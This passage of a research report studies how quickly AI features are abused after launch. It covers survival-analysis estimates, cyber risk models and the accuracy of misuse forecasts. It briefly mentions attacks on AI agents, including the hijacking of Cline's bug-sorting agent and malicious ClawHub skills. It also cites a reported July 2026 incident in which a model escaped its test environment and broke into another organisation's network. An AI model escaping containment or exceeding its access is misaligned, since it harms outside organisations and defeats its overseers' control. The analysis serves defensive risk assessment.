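The usual formula for these ranges, Greenwood's, understates the uncertainty in small samples. The table instead uses a hand calculation from *Some considerations in the design and interpretation of antimalarial drug trials*. The first step is to divide the number of features still free of abuse after the latest abuse date by S(t), which gives the number of fully observed features that would provide the same amount of evidence. For large-scale abuse at one year, that is 9 ÷ 0.655, or about 13.75 features. Wilson's method, a standard formula for proportions in small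 samples, then gives a range of 15 to 60% for a proportion of 35% in a sample of 13.75.

Each range applies to a single date. *Confidence bands in survival analysis* describes a simulation with 200 subjects, repeated 1,000 times. The entire true curve stayed inside 95% limits like these in only 38.8% of the repetitions.

The ranges also account only for chance, not for uncertainty in the dates. The method assumes exact dates, as D'Arrigo and colleagues note, but many of the lags are upper limits, which makes abuse look slower than it was. For FakeApp, DeepNude, Stable Diffusion and ElevenLabs, the lag to large-scale abuse is measured to the date of the first usable count. If abuse of all four had reached that scale within six months, the estimated chance of large-scale abuse within six months would be 47% instead of 20%.

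A single disputed case can also change the probability. The fake banking apps in Android Market may never have captured a password. If they are excluded, the store's first abuse would come later, possibly not until DroidDream at 28 months, and the two-year chance would fall from 57% to 50%. Two misleading apps from June 2010 don't count as the first abuse instead, because a security researcher built them for research (Google, 2010).

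The threshold of 1,000 people or items, or 10 organisations, also affects the results. If it were ten times higher, Grok would still have passed it within about a week, even if only one in a hundred of its sexualised images was abusive. The Telegram account that ran on DeepNude's code would have passed it at 13 months, and face-swapped videos within two years of FakeApp's release. The lowest estimate for the Biden robocall would fall short, as would the confirmed counts for Stable Diffusion, ClawHub and Claude Code. If the calculation includes these four features only up to the date of their last count, the chance of large-scale abuse within one year falls from 35% to 7%, and the chance within two years falls from 49% to about 25%.

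In some cases, the choice of threshold hardly changes the lag. The DroidDream apps passed even the higher threshold within four days, according to the download figures in Silicon UK's *Google Issues Android Security Patch, After Attacks*. But the lag for email depends heavily on the threshold. The DEC mailing of 1978 went to about 400 or 600 people, depending on the source, so a threshold of 300 people would include it and cut the lag from 24 years to six. If abuse instead counted as large-scale only once most email was spam, the lag would be about 31 years.

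### Updating after a quiet start

A forecaster who checks a feature some time after release knows more than one who forecasts on launch day. If the feature has been free of abuse until time t, the chance of abuse during the following period s is:

**P(abuse by t + s, given none by t) = 1 − S(t + s) / S(t)**

Cancer researchers use the same ratio for patients who have already survived some years. *Conditional recurrence-free survival after curative esophagectomy* notes that restarting the calculation with only the patients still under observation works equally well, which makes the result easy to check.

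S(t) is 0.563 at one month and 0.500 at one year, so a feature with no abuse after one month has a 1 − 0.500/0.563, or 11%, chance of a first abuse in the remaining eleven months. Counting the cases directly gives the same answer, since nine of the sixteen features were still free of abuse after a month and one of them, Claude Code, was abused before the end of the year. On launch day the chance for the whole year was 50%, so a month without abuse lowers the estimate substantially. But the 11% is very uncertain because it rests on one case in nine, and its 95% range is 2 to 44%.

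A quiet start is much less reassuring about large-scale abuse. On launch day, the chance of it within a year is 35%. After six quiet months, the chance for the next twelve months is 1 − 0.509/0.800, or 36%. The four late counts partly explain this, since abuse that was already large-scale at six months would still look quiet. But some of the delay is probably real, because abusers need time to find victims and a way to get paid.

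A lack of press reports is also weaker evidence than an actual lack of abuse. Suppose that half of all first abuses remain unreported after a month. At that point, 44% of features have been abused, and half of those, 22% of all features, have no reported abuse. Another 56% have not been abused. The chance that a feature with no reported abuse has already been abused is then 22 ÷ (22 + 56), or 28%. A company with its own records of complaints and banned accounts can update its estimate better than an outsider who relies on newspapers.

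### What a biased list does

Suppose a researcher remembers ten launches, nine of which led to abuse. The base rate appears to be 90%. But if the researcher has forgotten forty launches that led to no abuse, the real rate is 9 out of 50, or 18%.

The sixteen features in the table have the same problem. Fifteen eventually saw abuse, eight of them within a year, and the exception, GPT-2, is famous because people had predicted a flood of abuse. If the table left out forty comparable launches from the same period that saw no abuse in their first year, the one-year chance of a first abuse would be 8 out of 56, or 14%, instead of 50%. The Kaplan-Meier estimator can't account for launches missing from the table, because it only corrects for listed features that researchers stopped watching.

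A better list starts from releases, and companies' release notes are one possible source. OpenClaw's changelog, for example, dates each new function, whether or not anybody abused it. A researcher could take every feature that five AI companies announced in one quarter and search for abuse of each after a month, a year and two years. Another possible source is a catalogue of all skill marketplaces that opened in a given year, including those that attracted no attackers or hardly any users.

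Most entries in release notes are harmless changes, such as a new colour scheme, and including them would push the base rate towards zero. The researcher therefore has to decide from the announcement alone which features are comparable. One rule might be to include any feature that lets people generate realistic media, run strangers' code or spend money. It would help if one person made the list and another searched for abuse, since someone who already knows about a scandal is tempted to include the product behind it. Obscure features need as thorough a search as famous ones.

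Even an unbiased list of past launches must be fairly long to give a precise estimate. If 9 out of 50 launches led to abuse within a year, the 95% range would be about 10 to 31%. If none did, the range runs from zero to 1 − 0.025^(1/N), where N is the number of launches. A company that saw no abuse after its last ten launches can therefore rule out only rates above 31%, while fifty such launches would let it rule out rates above 7%.

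### Abuse as a matter of user numbers

The estimates so far are the same for a feature with a hundred users as for one with a hundred million. A simple model can account for the number of users. Suppose a feature gains *a* new users every month and first abuse occurs at a rate of *r* per user-month (one person using the feature for one month).

After t months there are *a*t users. Their number has grown steadily from zero, so together they have used the feature for *a*t²/2 user-months. The expected number of abuses is r*a*t²/2, and if abuses are independent of one another, the probability that none has happened yet is:

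**S(t) = e^(−r*a*t²/2)**

Setting this equal to one half gives the median lag:

**t = √(2 ln 2 / (r*a*))**

With one abuse per million user-months and 10,000 new users a month, the median lag is 11.8 months. With a million new users a month, it is 1.2 months. The median lag is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of new users a month, so a hundred times as many new users shorten it only tenfold.

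That changes when a company adds a feature to a product that people already use. If N people get the feature on the same day, the median lag is ln 2/(rN), so multiplying the number of users by 100 divides the median lag by 100. At the same rate of abuse, a feature released to 100 million existing users would have a median lag of about five hours.

Email and Sora 2 allow a rough test. The Mary Sue's *Today in History*, a weak source for this number, says the ARPANET had 2,600 users in 1978. If they had joined steadily since early 1972, about 35 would have joined each month, and together they would have used email for about 97,500 user-months before the DEC mailing. Sora's app had a million downloads in less than five days, a pace of at least six million a month. If the two products had the same rate of abuse per user, this faster adoption would shorten email's 75-month lag to between five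 and six days, and abuse of Sora did appear within days.

The agreement is partly luck. A single abuse after 97,500 user-months is compatible with any rate from one per 26,000 user-months to one per four million. The rate also varies widely between features. Nearly every use of DeepNude on a picture of a real woman was abuse, so its rate may have been closer to one abuse per two user-months. At that rate, even a feature with 100 new users a month would have a median lag of five days.

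The model also covers only the first abuse. One abuser with the right tools can reach a large audience, and Slaton told Garfinkel that mailing six million addresses was as cost-effective as mailing one million. Large-scale email abuse therefore depended more on how many people an abuser could reach than on how many users became abusers.

### Are lags getting shorter?

In the table, lags are much shorter for newer features. The seven products released before 2018 have lags to first recorded abuse of 14 months to 14 years. Every later feature with recorded abuse had its first case within six months. If lags were unrelated to release dates, a split this clean among the fifteen features would occur by chance about once in 6,400 times. Lags to large-scale abuse also split cleanly, at no more than 13 months for the newer features and at least 28 months for the older ones.

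But recent features can't have long recorded lags yet. The same problem may exaggerate the fall in Flashpoint's averages for software flaws. *Hospital length of stay for COVID-19 patients* describes this bias in an epidemic, where it is worst while cases are growing quickly. Abuse of AI may also be growing quickly. According to Time, reports of people using AI maliciously have risen eightfold since 2022.

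A fairer comparison covers only the first eleven months after each release, because ClawHub, the youngest feature, has been open for that long. In that period, none of the seven older products had recorded abuse, compared with eight of the nine newer features. The difference remains, but harmless launches missing from the table could account for much of it. Zero out of seven is compatible with a true rate of up to 41%. The table surely omits far more than eleven harmless launches since 2018, and adding just eleven would lower the newer features' rate to 8 out of 20, or 40%.

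The mix of products has also changed. Most of the older ones are networks, stores and a music player, while many of the newer ones produce fake images or voices that can be harmful in themselves. Comparing only similar products leaves very few cases. Among stores and registries for other people's software, the lag was 14 years for PyPI, four years for Apple's store, 14 months for Google's, seven and a half years for npm and three weeks for ClawHub. The newest has the shortest lag, but npm opened after both app stores and had a longer lag than either.

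Record-keeping has probably improved too. Nobody kept a national count of iPod robberies, whereas researchers were counting Grok's images within days. Some of the older recorded lags would be shorter if anyone had been watching as closely.

Faster adoption could explain much of whatever real trend is left, as the comparison of email with Sora suggests, but it can't explain all of it. Grok posted about fourteen times as many images in the nine days after Musk's post as in the nine days before, and X's user base can't have grown fourteenfold in that time. The feature had become easier to abuse and better known, so each user was more likely to abuse it. Specialised tools have a similar effect. According to *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025), dozens of "nudifier" apps now let people without technical skills make sexual fakes in minutes. In the model's terms, *r* has risen along with *a*.

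For a feature that is easy to misuse and reaches millions of people at once, the lags of a few days recorded since 2022 are a better guide than the whole table's six-month median. A feature with few users, or one that criminals can exploit only after building their own tools, may still go months or years before its first recorded abuse.

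## Do capability tests warn of misuse?

Capability tests show what an AI model could help an attacker do, but they have rarely given useful warning of when abuse would begin. General capability tests came years too early or after attackers had started. Demonstrations against a particular product were better timed, but gave only days or weeks of warning.

### From a test result to a victim

Goldstein and Sastry (2024), in *The PPOu Framework*, divide the problem into three questions: whether people could use an AI system for a given harm at all, how well it would work, and whether anyone uses it that way in practice. Attackers must also be able to get the model, and their attack must get past the victim's defences. That makes five links between a test and a loss:

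| Link | What it needs | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do the task | At least one success | Testers who try to misuse it |
| It does the task well enough | Reliable results, at a lower cost than existing methods | Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, and experiments with people |
| Attackers can get the model | Weak safeguards, a stolen account or an open-weight model | Tests of safeguards |
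| Attackers choose to use it | Savings on something that really holds them back | Criminal forums and AI companies' records |
| The attack causes harm | Defenders who fail to stop it | Reports from victims and investigators |

A capability test covers only the first link and part of the second. A model's failure on a test is weaker evidence than a pass, because the testers may not have found the right instructions or tools. Goldstein and Sastry cite a study in which adding "Take a deep breath" to a request improved a model's performance.

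### Where would AI save attackers the most?

A test is more informative if it measures something that attackers find difficult. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) looked for those difficulties on behalf of Google DeepMind in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. They began with more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, catalogued by Google's threat intelligence team. Attackers had asked for help with tasks such as researching published software flaws, encrypting malware and writing more persuasive fraudulent emails. The researchers used these records and other incident data to select seven types of attack, including phishing, malware and zero-day attacks.

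They then asked ten of Google's offensive security experts to estimate the resources needed to repeat each stage of thirteen famous attacks without AI. Any stage that took at least 10% of an attack's total counted as a bottleneck. Building malware and other tools took 36% of the resources on average and was a bottleneck in nine of the thirteen attacks. Gathering information about the target took 19% and was a bottleneck in seven.

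These shares limit how much a single ability can save. If AI made tool-building free, the average attack would still cost 64% as much as before. The shares are rough, since only one or two experts estimated the cost of each attack. The SolarWinds hack alone raised the final stage's share from 11% to 18%.

The thirteen attacks were also exceptionally damaging, and governments carried out several of them. Ordinary criminals have different bottlenecks. In the Google experts' estimates, building the tools cost about $207,000 on average. The people who attacked ClawHub could rent their malware for $500 to $1,000 a month, so a model that writes excellent malware would save them very little.

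Rodriguez and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 unpublished hacking challenges related to the bottlenecks. It solved 6 of the 10 easiest and 5 of the other 40. It succeeded most often at avoiding detection (40%) and least often at exploiting software flaws (6%). The researchers concluded that the model could not give attackers breakthrough abilities and that AI mainly made attacks faster and larger.

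The framework helps defenders decide what to protect first. They could not have used it to anticipate the first abuse, because it was built on thousands of past attempts.

### Why a high score can mean only moderate risk

Lukošiūtė and Swanda argue in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) that test scores are a poor guide to real-world risk without an analysis of how attackers behave. In their view, attackers adopt AI if it cuts costs, lets them attack many more victims, requires little skill or helps them evade defences. The resulting harm depends on who adopts it, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible and how many new attackers it brings in.

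Phishing is the main example. The FBI's complaint centre saw no notable increase in phishing reports in 2023, after ChatGPT's release, even though language models write fluent emails. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, recorded a gradual rise in phishing until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of Freenom, a service that gave away web addresses. If losing free web addresses reduced phishing that much, the difficulty of writing emails was probably not what limited it.

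Tests may also measure a quality that scammers don't want. Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite the researcher Cormac Herley's argument that scammers write implausible emails so that only the most gullible people reply. A model that writes more convincing emails could then waste a scammer's time by drawing replies from less gullible people. The argument applies less to romance scams, where criminals adopted chatbots to sound more natural.

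Lukošiūtė and Swanda also wrote 100 technical questions that an attacker might ask, worded to sound innocent. Three leading models answered 90 to 99% of the questions and got 33 to 55% right. The researchers rated the risk as moderate. The chatbots helped people use known methods a little faster, but users still needed technical knowledge to benefit.

That judgement was about chatbots that answer questions, and agents soon changed the situation. Lukošiūtė and Swanda had themselves warned that automating the work after a break-in would save labour and let attackers expand their operations. In 2025 an extortionist used Claude Code for much of that work.

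They also discuss the main objection to their view, that nobody can reliably predict which abilities will become dangerous, so researchers should test widely. They reply that researchers can't study everything and need some way to set priorities. The two positions are compatible if researchers use broad, low-effort tests to notice new abilities, then study attackers' needs to decide which abilities to prepare for.

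### How the quantitative risk models work

In December 2025 the research organisation SaferAI published an attempt to put numbers on the whole chain. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe the general method. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply it to nine scenarios, which range from an amateur's phishing emails to ransomware, sabotage of electricity networks and espionage by a leading state. For each scenario they calculate:

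**Yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success**

The baseline estimate, without AI, assumes that 10 criminal groups each make 200 ransomware attempts a year on small companies. An attack has nine steps that can fail, each with a 50 to 90% chance of success. Multiplying these chances gives each attempt a 6.4% chance of success, or 128 successful attacks a year. At about $0.8 million each in ransom and recovery costs, the damage comes to $102 million a year. Even if AI made the hardest step, running malicious code on the victim's computers, certain to succeed, the damage would only double.

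The next task is to estimate uplift, the increase in attackers' success, speed or scale due to AI. Murray and colleagues used two benchmarks: Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, a set of real software flaws whose finders earned rewards. Estimators judged how each factor would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve benchmark tasks up to a certain difficulty.

Nine cybersecurity experts did this for ransomware against small companies, in two rounds with a discussion in between. For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues had the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts, and a human expert checked the answers for implausible values. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) argues for simulated panels of this kind, which are cheap enough to produce thousands of estimates and fast enough to keep up with changing threats.

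### A three-step example

A Bayesian network combines the estimates. It is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, and each effect's probabilities depend on its causes. Here, arrows lead from the benchmark result to every factor in the formula.

Suppose an attack has only three steps, and attackers have either a weak model that solves the easy benchmark tasks or a strong one that also solves the hard tasks. The numbers are invented:

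| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of getting into the network | 50% | 80% |
| Chance of taking control, once inside | 40% | 50% |
| Chance of locking the files, once in control | 50% | 50% |
| **Chance that the whole attack succeeds** | **10%** | **20%** |
| Attackers | 10 | 12 |
| Attempts per attacker each year | 20 | 25 |
| Damage per success | $1 million | $1 million |
| **Yearly damage** | **$20 million** | **$60 million** |

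With the strong model, attackers make 300 attempts a year instead of 200, and each attempt is twice as likely to succeed, so the damage triples even though neither factor more than doubles.

If the attackers are equally likely to have either model, the expected damage is $40 million, halfway between the two models' figures. Averaging each factor separately and then multiplying would give only $36 million, because it ignores that a strong model raises several factors at once. The network avoids this error by selecting the model first and then using that model's factors.

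The real networks use ranges instead of single numbers. A computer picks one expert, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges and multiplies the values. Repeating this 100,000 times shows how widely the total could vary.

### What the models found

With the AI of late 2025, expected damage was higher than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios, and it rose most for amateur phishing. Expected damage fell for ransomware against large companies and for espionage by leading states. The simulated experts predicted that AI tools of the time would hinder such skilled attackers. They also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the original estimates, which lowers the average by cutting off very large losses, so part of the fall is probably an error caused by the method.

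Expected damage rose significantly again for AI that could solve every benchmark task. In the models, AI did not consistently help amateurs more than professionals, or the reverse.

The ranges are very wide. For ransomware against small companies, the simulated experts' estimates were:

| | AI of late 2025 | AI that solves every benchmark task |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 12 (4–58) | 18 (5–64) |
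| Attempts per group each year | 215 (71–588) | 250 (72–712) |
| Chance of success | 1.6% (0.4–15%) | 4.4% (1.3–18%) |
| Yearly damage | $103 million ($9 million–$1.7 billion) | $196 million ($30 million–$2.9 billion) |

The first number in each cell is the most likely value, and the range in brackets covers 90% of the results. The $103 million can't be compared directly with the $102 million calculated without AI, because it is the peak of a very lopsided distribution and the $102 million came from multiplying best guesses. Their being almost the same therefore doesn't show that AI made no difference. The upper end of the range for late 2025 is about 200 times the lower end, so the most likely value alone isn't much use for planning.

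Human experts expected much more damage from AI than the simulated experts did. The simulated experts' estimates of the chance that each step succeeds were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. Because these differences multiply, the two groups' estimates of the increase in total damage sometimes differed more than tenfold.

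The simulated experts also sometimes made the logical mistake of predicting less harm from a more capable model, although their instructions said that it could do everything the weaker one could. The humans made mistakes too. One gave an estimate that was a third of the figure without AI, and another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty.

The human experts disagreed about the questions Lukošiūtė and Swanda had raised. Some said AI would bring in few new ransomware attackers because the hardest part is getting an established gang to accept you. LockBit, for example, had demanded a deposit of one bitcoin. Others thought newcomers could use old ransomware code that anyone can download. The experts also debated whether gangs would want to make many more attacks, since that might attract the police.

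There is too little data on damage that investigators can trace to AI to tell which group was closer to the truth. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. Their models assume that attackers have full access to the AI and that defenders don't improve. The models also leave out feedback, such as more criminals joining in when attacks become profitable. Multiplying the four factors also compounds their errors. If each factor is twice as high as it should be, the result is sixteen times too high.

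### Test scores in late 2026

Models have improved much since those estimates. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says that in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. On 1 December the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had solved its hardest simulation in every completed run. The simulated network had stronger security, and its designers had not deliberately planted a way in. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every attempt at the same simulation.

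Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. The quickest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. But no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The institute had tested the models without their cybersecurity safeguards, so the result doesn't show what a criminal could do with the public version.

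Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes a July 2026 incident in which a model escaped its test environment, found new software flaws and broke into another organisation's working network. The incident shows that a model can carry out a break-in by itself outside a simulation, though it was a malfunction rather than abuse if nobody intended it. Like other security companies, Booz Allen gains from making the threat look urgent.

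Models this capable have probably passed the highest level in the December 2025 estimates. Forecasters therefore can't use those estimates to distinguish today's best models from stronger ones. They would need harder benchmarks and new answers from experts.

### Did any result come early enough?

A useful warning has to arrive early enough for defenders to act and late enough for them to take it seriously. Few test results have both a clear date and a later case of abuse to compare with:

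| Result | Later or earlier abuse | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| A student submits GPT-2's comments to a government website, October 2019 | 49 websites with largely AI-written articles, May 2023 | At most 43 months |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash solves 11 of 50 hacking challenges, March 2025 | Extortion with Claude Code, disclosed in August 2025 | At most 5 months, but the result was reassuring |
| Researchers show that a skill can run ransomware, December 2025 | First malicious skill on ClawHub, 27 January 2026 | 4 to 8 weeks |
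| A researcher shows how to hijack Cline's bug-sorting agent, early February 2026 | Attack on Cline's users, 17 February 2026 | About 1 to 2 weeks |
| Claude Mythos Preview completes The Last Ones, April 2026 | Extortion with Claude Code, disclosed in August 2025 | Negative: the abuse came at least 7 months earlier |

The ransomware skill demonstration was the best-timed warning. Its lead of four to eight weeks would have been enough to add a scanner to ClawHub before it opened, or at least before the first attack. The demonstration concerned a weakness in how people share skills and did not depend on an unusually capable model.

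In the Cline case, publishing the weakness may have helped cause the attack, which is a drawback of such demonstrations. If it did, the interval between the two measures how fast the attacker copied the idea, but is little help in estimating when the attack would otherwise have happened.

The general hacking tests were worse at warning of misuse. Murray and colleagues chose their starting point to represent a world in which AI gave attackers negligible help, citing Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success on only 5% of BountyBench tasks in February 2025. Yet within six months somebody had used Claude Code for large-scale extortion. The attacker may have used newer models, but even so, a low score did not guarantee several months without serious misuse.

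By contrast, a company that waited for a model to complete The Last Ones before preparing for attacks with agents would have started too late. Tests of fully independent attacks require more of a model than criminals need, because a person can step in wherever the model gets stuck. In the espionage campaign of September 2025, people still made a few important decisions.

The April result may still have been an early sign of more autonomous attacks. Booz Allen cites reports from mid-August 2026 that suspected Chinese state hackers had used autonomous tools against several government organisations in an Asian country. That would be about four months' warning of a more advanced form of abuse. The December results are too recent to compare with any later abuse.

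The table also leaves out false alarms, such as one that Lukošiūtė and Swanda describe. Since 2013, researchers have published thousands of papers on adversarial examples, images with small, calculated changes that make an AI system misidentify them. By 2025, there was no documented case of a criminal using the technique to cause harm in a working system. This case is censored, with a minimum lag of more than eleven years. Without a full list that includes such false alarms, we can't calculate how often misuse follows alarming test results.

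### Can the risk models give a date?

The risk models estimate levels of damage. In the method paper by Murray, Barrett and colleagues, a typical conclusion is that if an AI model scores above a certain level, one can be 90% confident that expected yearly damage will exceed $1 billion. A regulator could use such a statement to set a limit, but not to predict the month of the first attack.

Uplift estimates in biology have the same form. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. That estimate rose to 1.5% if AI gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Even at 1.5% a year, the chance of a decade without such an epidemic would be 86%, so ten years without one would be only weak evidence against the estimate.

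An estimated attack rate can sometimes be converted into a waiting time. If AI adds 12 successful attacks a year and they occur at random, the first will come after one month on average. But that month starts once attackers have fully adopted the AI, because the risk models compare a world in which no attacker uses it with one in which all of them do. The average lag from the AI's release is therefore one month if criminals switch at once and 13 months if they take a year to give up methods that still make money, although the risk model would give 12 attacks a year in both cases.

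## How good are experts and crowds at forecasting misuse?

Experts foresaw many of the main kinds of AI abuse years ahead, but they have been poor at predicting when abuse would begin. Few forecasts of misuse are precise enough to check. Forecasts of AI capabilities are easier to check, and many were too cautious.

### How to score a forecast

In an expert panel, specialists give estimates, and the organisers often take the median. In a Delphi study, the panel answers anonymously over several rounds, and members can revise their answers after reading one another's reasons. In a forecasting tournament, people give probabilities for future events, and the organisers later score those forecasts. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a 2011–2015 tournament sponsored by the US intelligence research agency IARPA showed that scoring forecasts can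 identify unusually accurate people. Researchers call the best of them superforecasters.

The usual measure of forecasting accuracy is the Brier score. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, averaged over all the questions, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

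Suppose a company launches five features and criminals abuse one of them within a year:

| Forecaster | Probability for the abused feature | Probability for each of the other four | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 0% | 0% | 0% | (1 + 4 × 0) ÷ 5 = 0.20 |
| Always says 20% | 20% | 20% | (0.64 + 4 × 0.04) ÷ 5 = 0.16 |
| Tells the features apart | 60% | 10% | (0.16 + 4 × 0.01) ÷ 5 = 0.04 |

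*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) names two qualities that the score rewards, calibration and resolution. A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. Resolution means giving higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't. The forecaster who always says 20% is perfectly calibrated here but has no resolution, so the forecast doesn't help the company decide which feature to protect.

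Scores from different sets of questions aren't comparable. If 4% of events happen, a forecaster who gives every event a 4% chance scores 0.038 without any ability to tell which ones will happen. The crowd on the forecasting website Metaculus once scored 0.207 on yes-or-no questions about AI. Metaculus rejected the claim that this was close to chance, and that score could well reflect more skill than a 0.038 on rare events.

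### RAND's question about a state cyberattack

In December 2025 the RAND Forecasting Initiative, a programme at the American research organisation RAND, posed the question *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025). It covered attacks on critical infrastructure in any G20 country before 1 July 2026. Sixty-seven people made 327 forecasts. The crowd's final probability was 4%, and no such attack occurred, which gives a Brier score of 0.0016. If one had occurred, the score would have been 0.92.

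One outcome is almost no evidence of calibration. If the real chance had been 20%, there would still have been no attack four times out of five, so this result is only 1.2 times as likely with a 4% chance as with a 20% chance. A run of 25 similar questions would be much better evidence. The chance that none of the 25 events would happen is 36% if each has a 4% chance, but only about 1 in 265 if each has a 20% chance.

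The 4% is also the last figure before the question closed, when hardly any time remained for a new attack, so it is a poor guide to what the crowd expected in December.

The rules for deciding the answer were generous in some ways. An outage of two hours or a loss of more than $1 million could count as disruption. AI-written phishing emails could count as substantial use of AI, and a credible report describing the attack as "AI-assisted" was enough proof. The attackers could count as state-linked if they appeared on an established list of such groups.

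Other rules were strict, excluding attacks by criminals and espionage that disrupted nothing. They would have ruled out both of the large campaigns that used Claude Code in 2025, one because the attacker was an extortionist and the other because the Chinese group was spying. RAND also counted only the 19 individual countries in the G20, so a blackout in Poland would not have counted, even though the European Union is a member.

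All the conditions, including public attribution to a state, also had to be met by the deadline. Anthropic disclosed the espionage campaign about two months after detecting it, so an attack in May or June 2026 could easily have happened without anyone publicly naming the state behind it in time.

A forecaster could therefore expect many attacks and still give a low probability. Suppose a disruptive cyberattack in the 19 countries is certain, there is a 40% chance that somebody attributes one to a state in time, and, if so, there is a 20% chance that reports describe that attack as AI-enabled. The forecast would be 0.4 × 0.2, or 8%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a headline such as "crowd sees little risk of AI cyberattacks" would misrepresent the forecast.

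For the same reason, one event narrowly failed to count towards a question on government restrictions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey that asked when the US, Britain or the EU would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds. On 12 June 2026, shortly after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released the models.

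### Predictions from 2018 and 2020

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) covers technology that already existed or seemed plausible within five years. It presents its scenarios as illustrations, "not intended to be definitive forecasts", so those that didn't happen shouldn't all count as errors. The scenarios still show whether experts anticipated the right kinds of misuse.

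| Abuse described in February 2018 | A later case | Time after the report |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating people with synthetic speech | Suspected theft from a British energy company, March 2019; clips of celebrities' voices, January 2023 | 13 months if the thieves used AI; otherwise almost 5 years |
| Posing as someone else in a video chat | Fraud against the engineering firm Arup, reported in February 2024 | 6 years |
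| Faking statements by political leaders | The Biden robocall, January 2024 | Almost 6 years |
| Using AI to judge how much victims would pay | Extortion with Claude Code, disclosed in August 2025 | 7½ years |
| Causing self-driving cars to crash with altered images | No documented criminal use of such images by 2025 | At least 7 years |

Earlier cases may exist for some of these, so the intervals are mostly upper limits. Some of the predictions also match the later cases only loosely. *Deepfake Media Forensics* describes the Arup case as impersonation of a senior executive, whereas Brundage and colleagues had imagined a chatbot that could eventually hold the video conversation by itself.

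The list also had no scenarios involving sexual images, even though people on Reddit had been making pornographic deepfakes since late 2017.

A year later, University College London (UCL) held a workshop at which 31 people from universities, companies, the police and government rated possible AI crimes. They considered how much harm each crime would do, how much criminals would gain, how feasible it was and how hard it would be to stop. Greatrix (2020), in *AI enabled future crime*, lists the six that caused the most concern:

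- fake audio and video of real people
- driverless vehicles as weapons
- phishing messages tailored to each victim
- disruption of systems that AI controls
- large-scale blackmail
- AI-written fake news

Fake audio and video, tailored phishing and AI-written news all became real problems. The workshop was partly right about blackmail. It had imagined software that would search ordinary people's data for embarrassing secrets, whereas the extortionist of 2025 attacked many organisations.

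Lancaster University's *UK law enforcement inadequately equipped to tackle AI-enabled crime* describes later research there and at the Alan Turing Institute, which found AI crime accelerating most clearly in financial crime, child sexual abuse material, phishing and romance scams. Driverless vehicles are not on that list, and child abuse material was not among UCL's top six. But the workshop looked up to 15 years ahead, so its participants' fears about vehicles could still come true by 2034.

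The workshop ranked AI-assisted stalking low because it could not operate at scale, although it could devastate individuals. Similar reasoning would have led forecasters to underestimate fake nudes. Each one targets a particular person, but Grok posted thousands of them.

It's easier to foresee a kind of abuse than its date, partly because most AI crimes are old crimes with new tools. Greatrix notes that criminals in Mexico had already used actors to pose as relatives in video calls and ask for money. Anyone who knew this could guess that fraudsters would want to use deepfakes. To predict when they would start, a forecaster in 2018 would also have had to know when a company would release a cheap, easy-to-use tool. A long list of possible abuses is also bound to include some that happen, because it doesn't have to rule any out.

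Brundage and colleagues cite one prediction with a deadline, from a survey at the Black Hat security conference in which 62% of respondents believed that attackers would use AI within 12 months. The 62% is a share of respondents, not a probability, so it has no meaningful Brier score. It is also uncertain whether the prediction came true. In February 2018 Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented AI attack, but they warned that it might be impossible to tell an AI attack from a human one.

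### Forecasts of what AI can do

The best recent test of forecasters comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and specialists answered questions about threats to humanity between June and October 2022. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the participants had assigned to what AI then achieved:

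| AI result | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

On the Olympiad question alone, the superforecasters' forecast of 2.3% would give a Brier score of 0.95, close to the worst possible. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes an experiment from 2021 to 2023 in which both specialists and superforecasters had already underestimated progress on tests such as MATH.

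The participants were cautious about some technologies but overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air. For 2024, superforecasters expected 0.32 million tonnes and specialists expected 0.60 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million.

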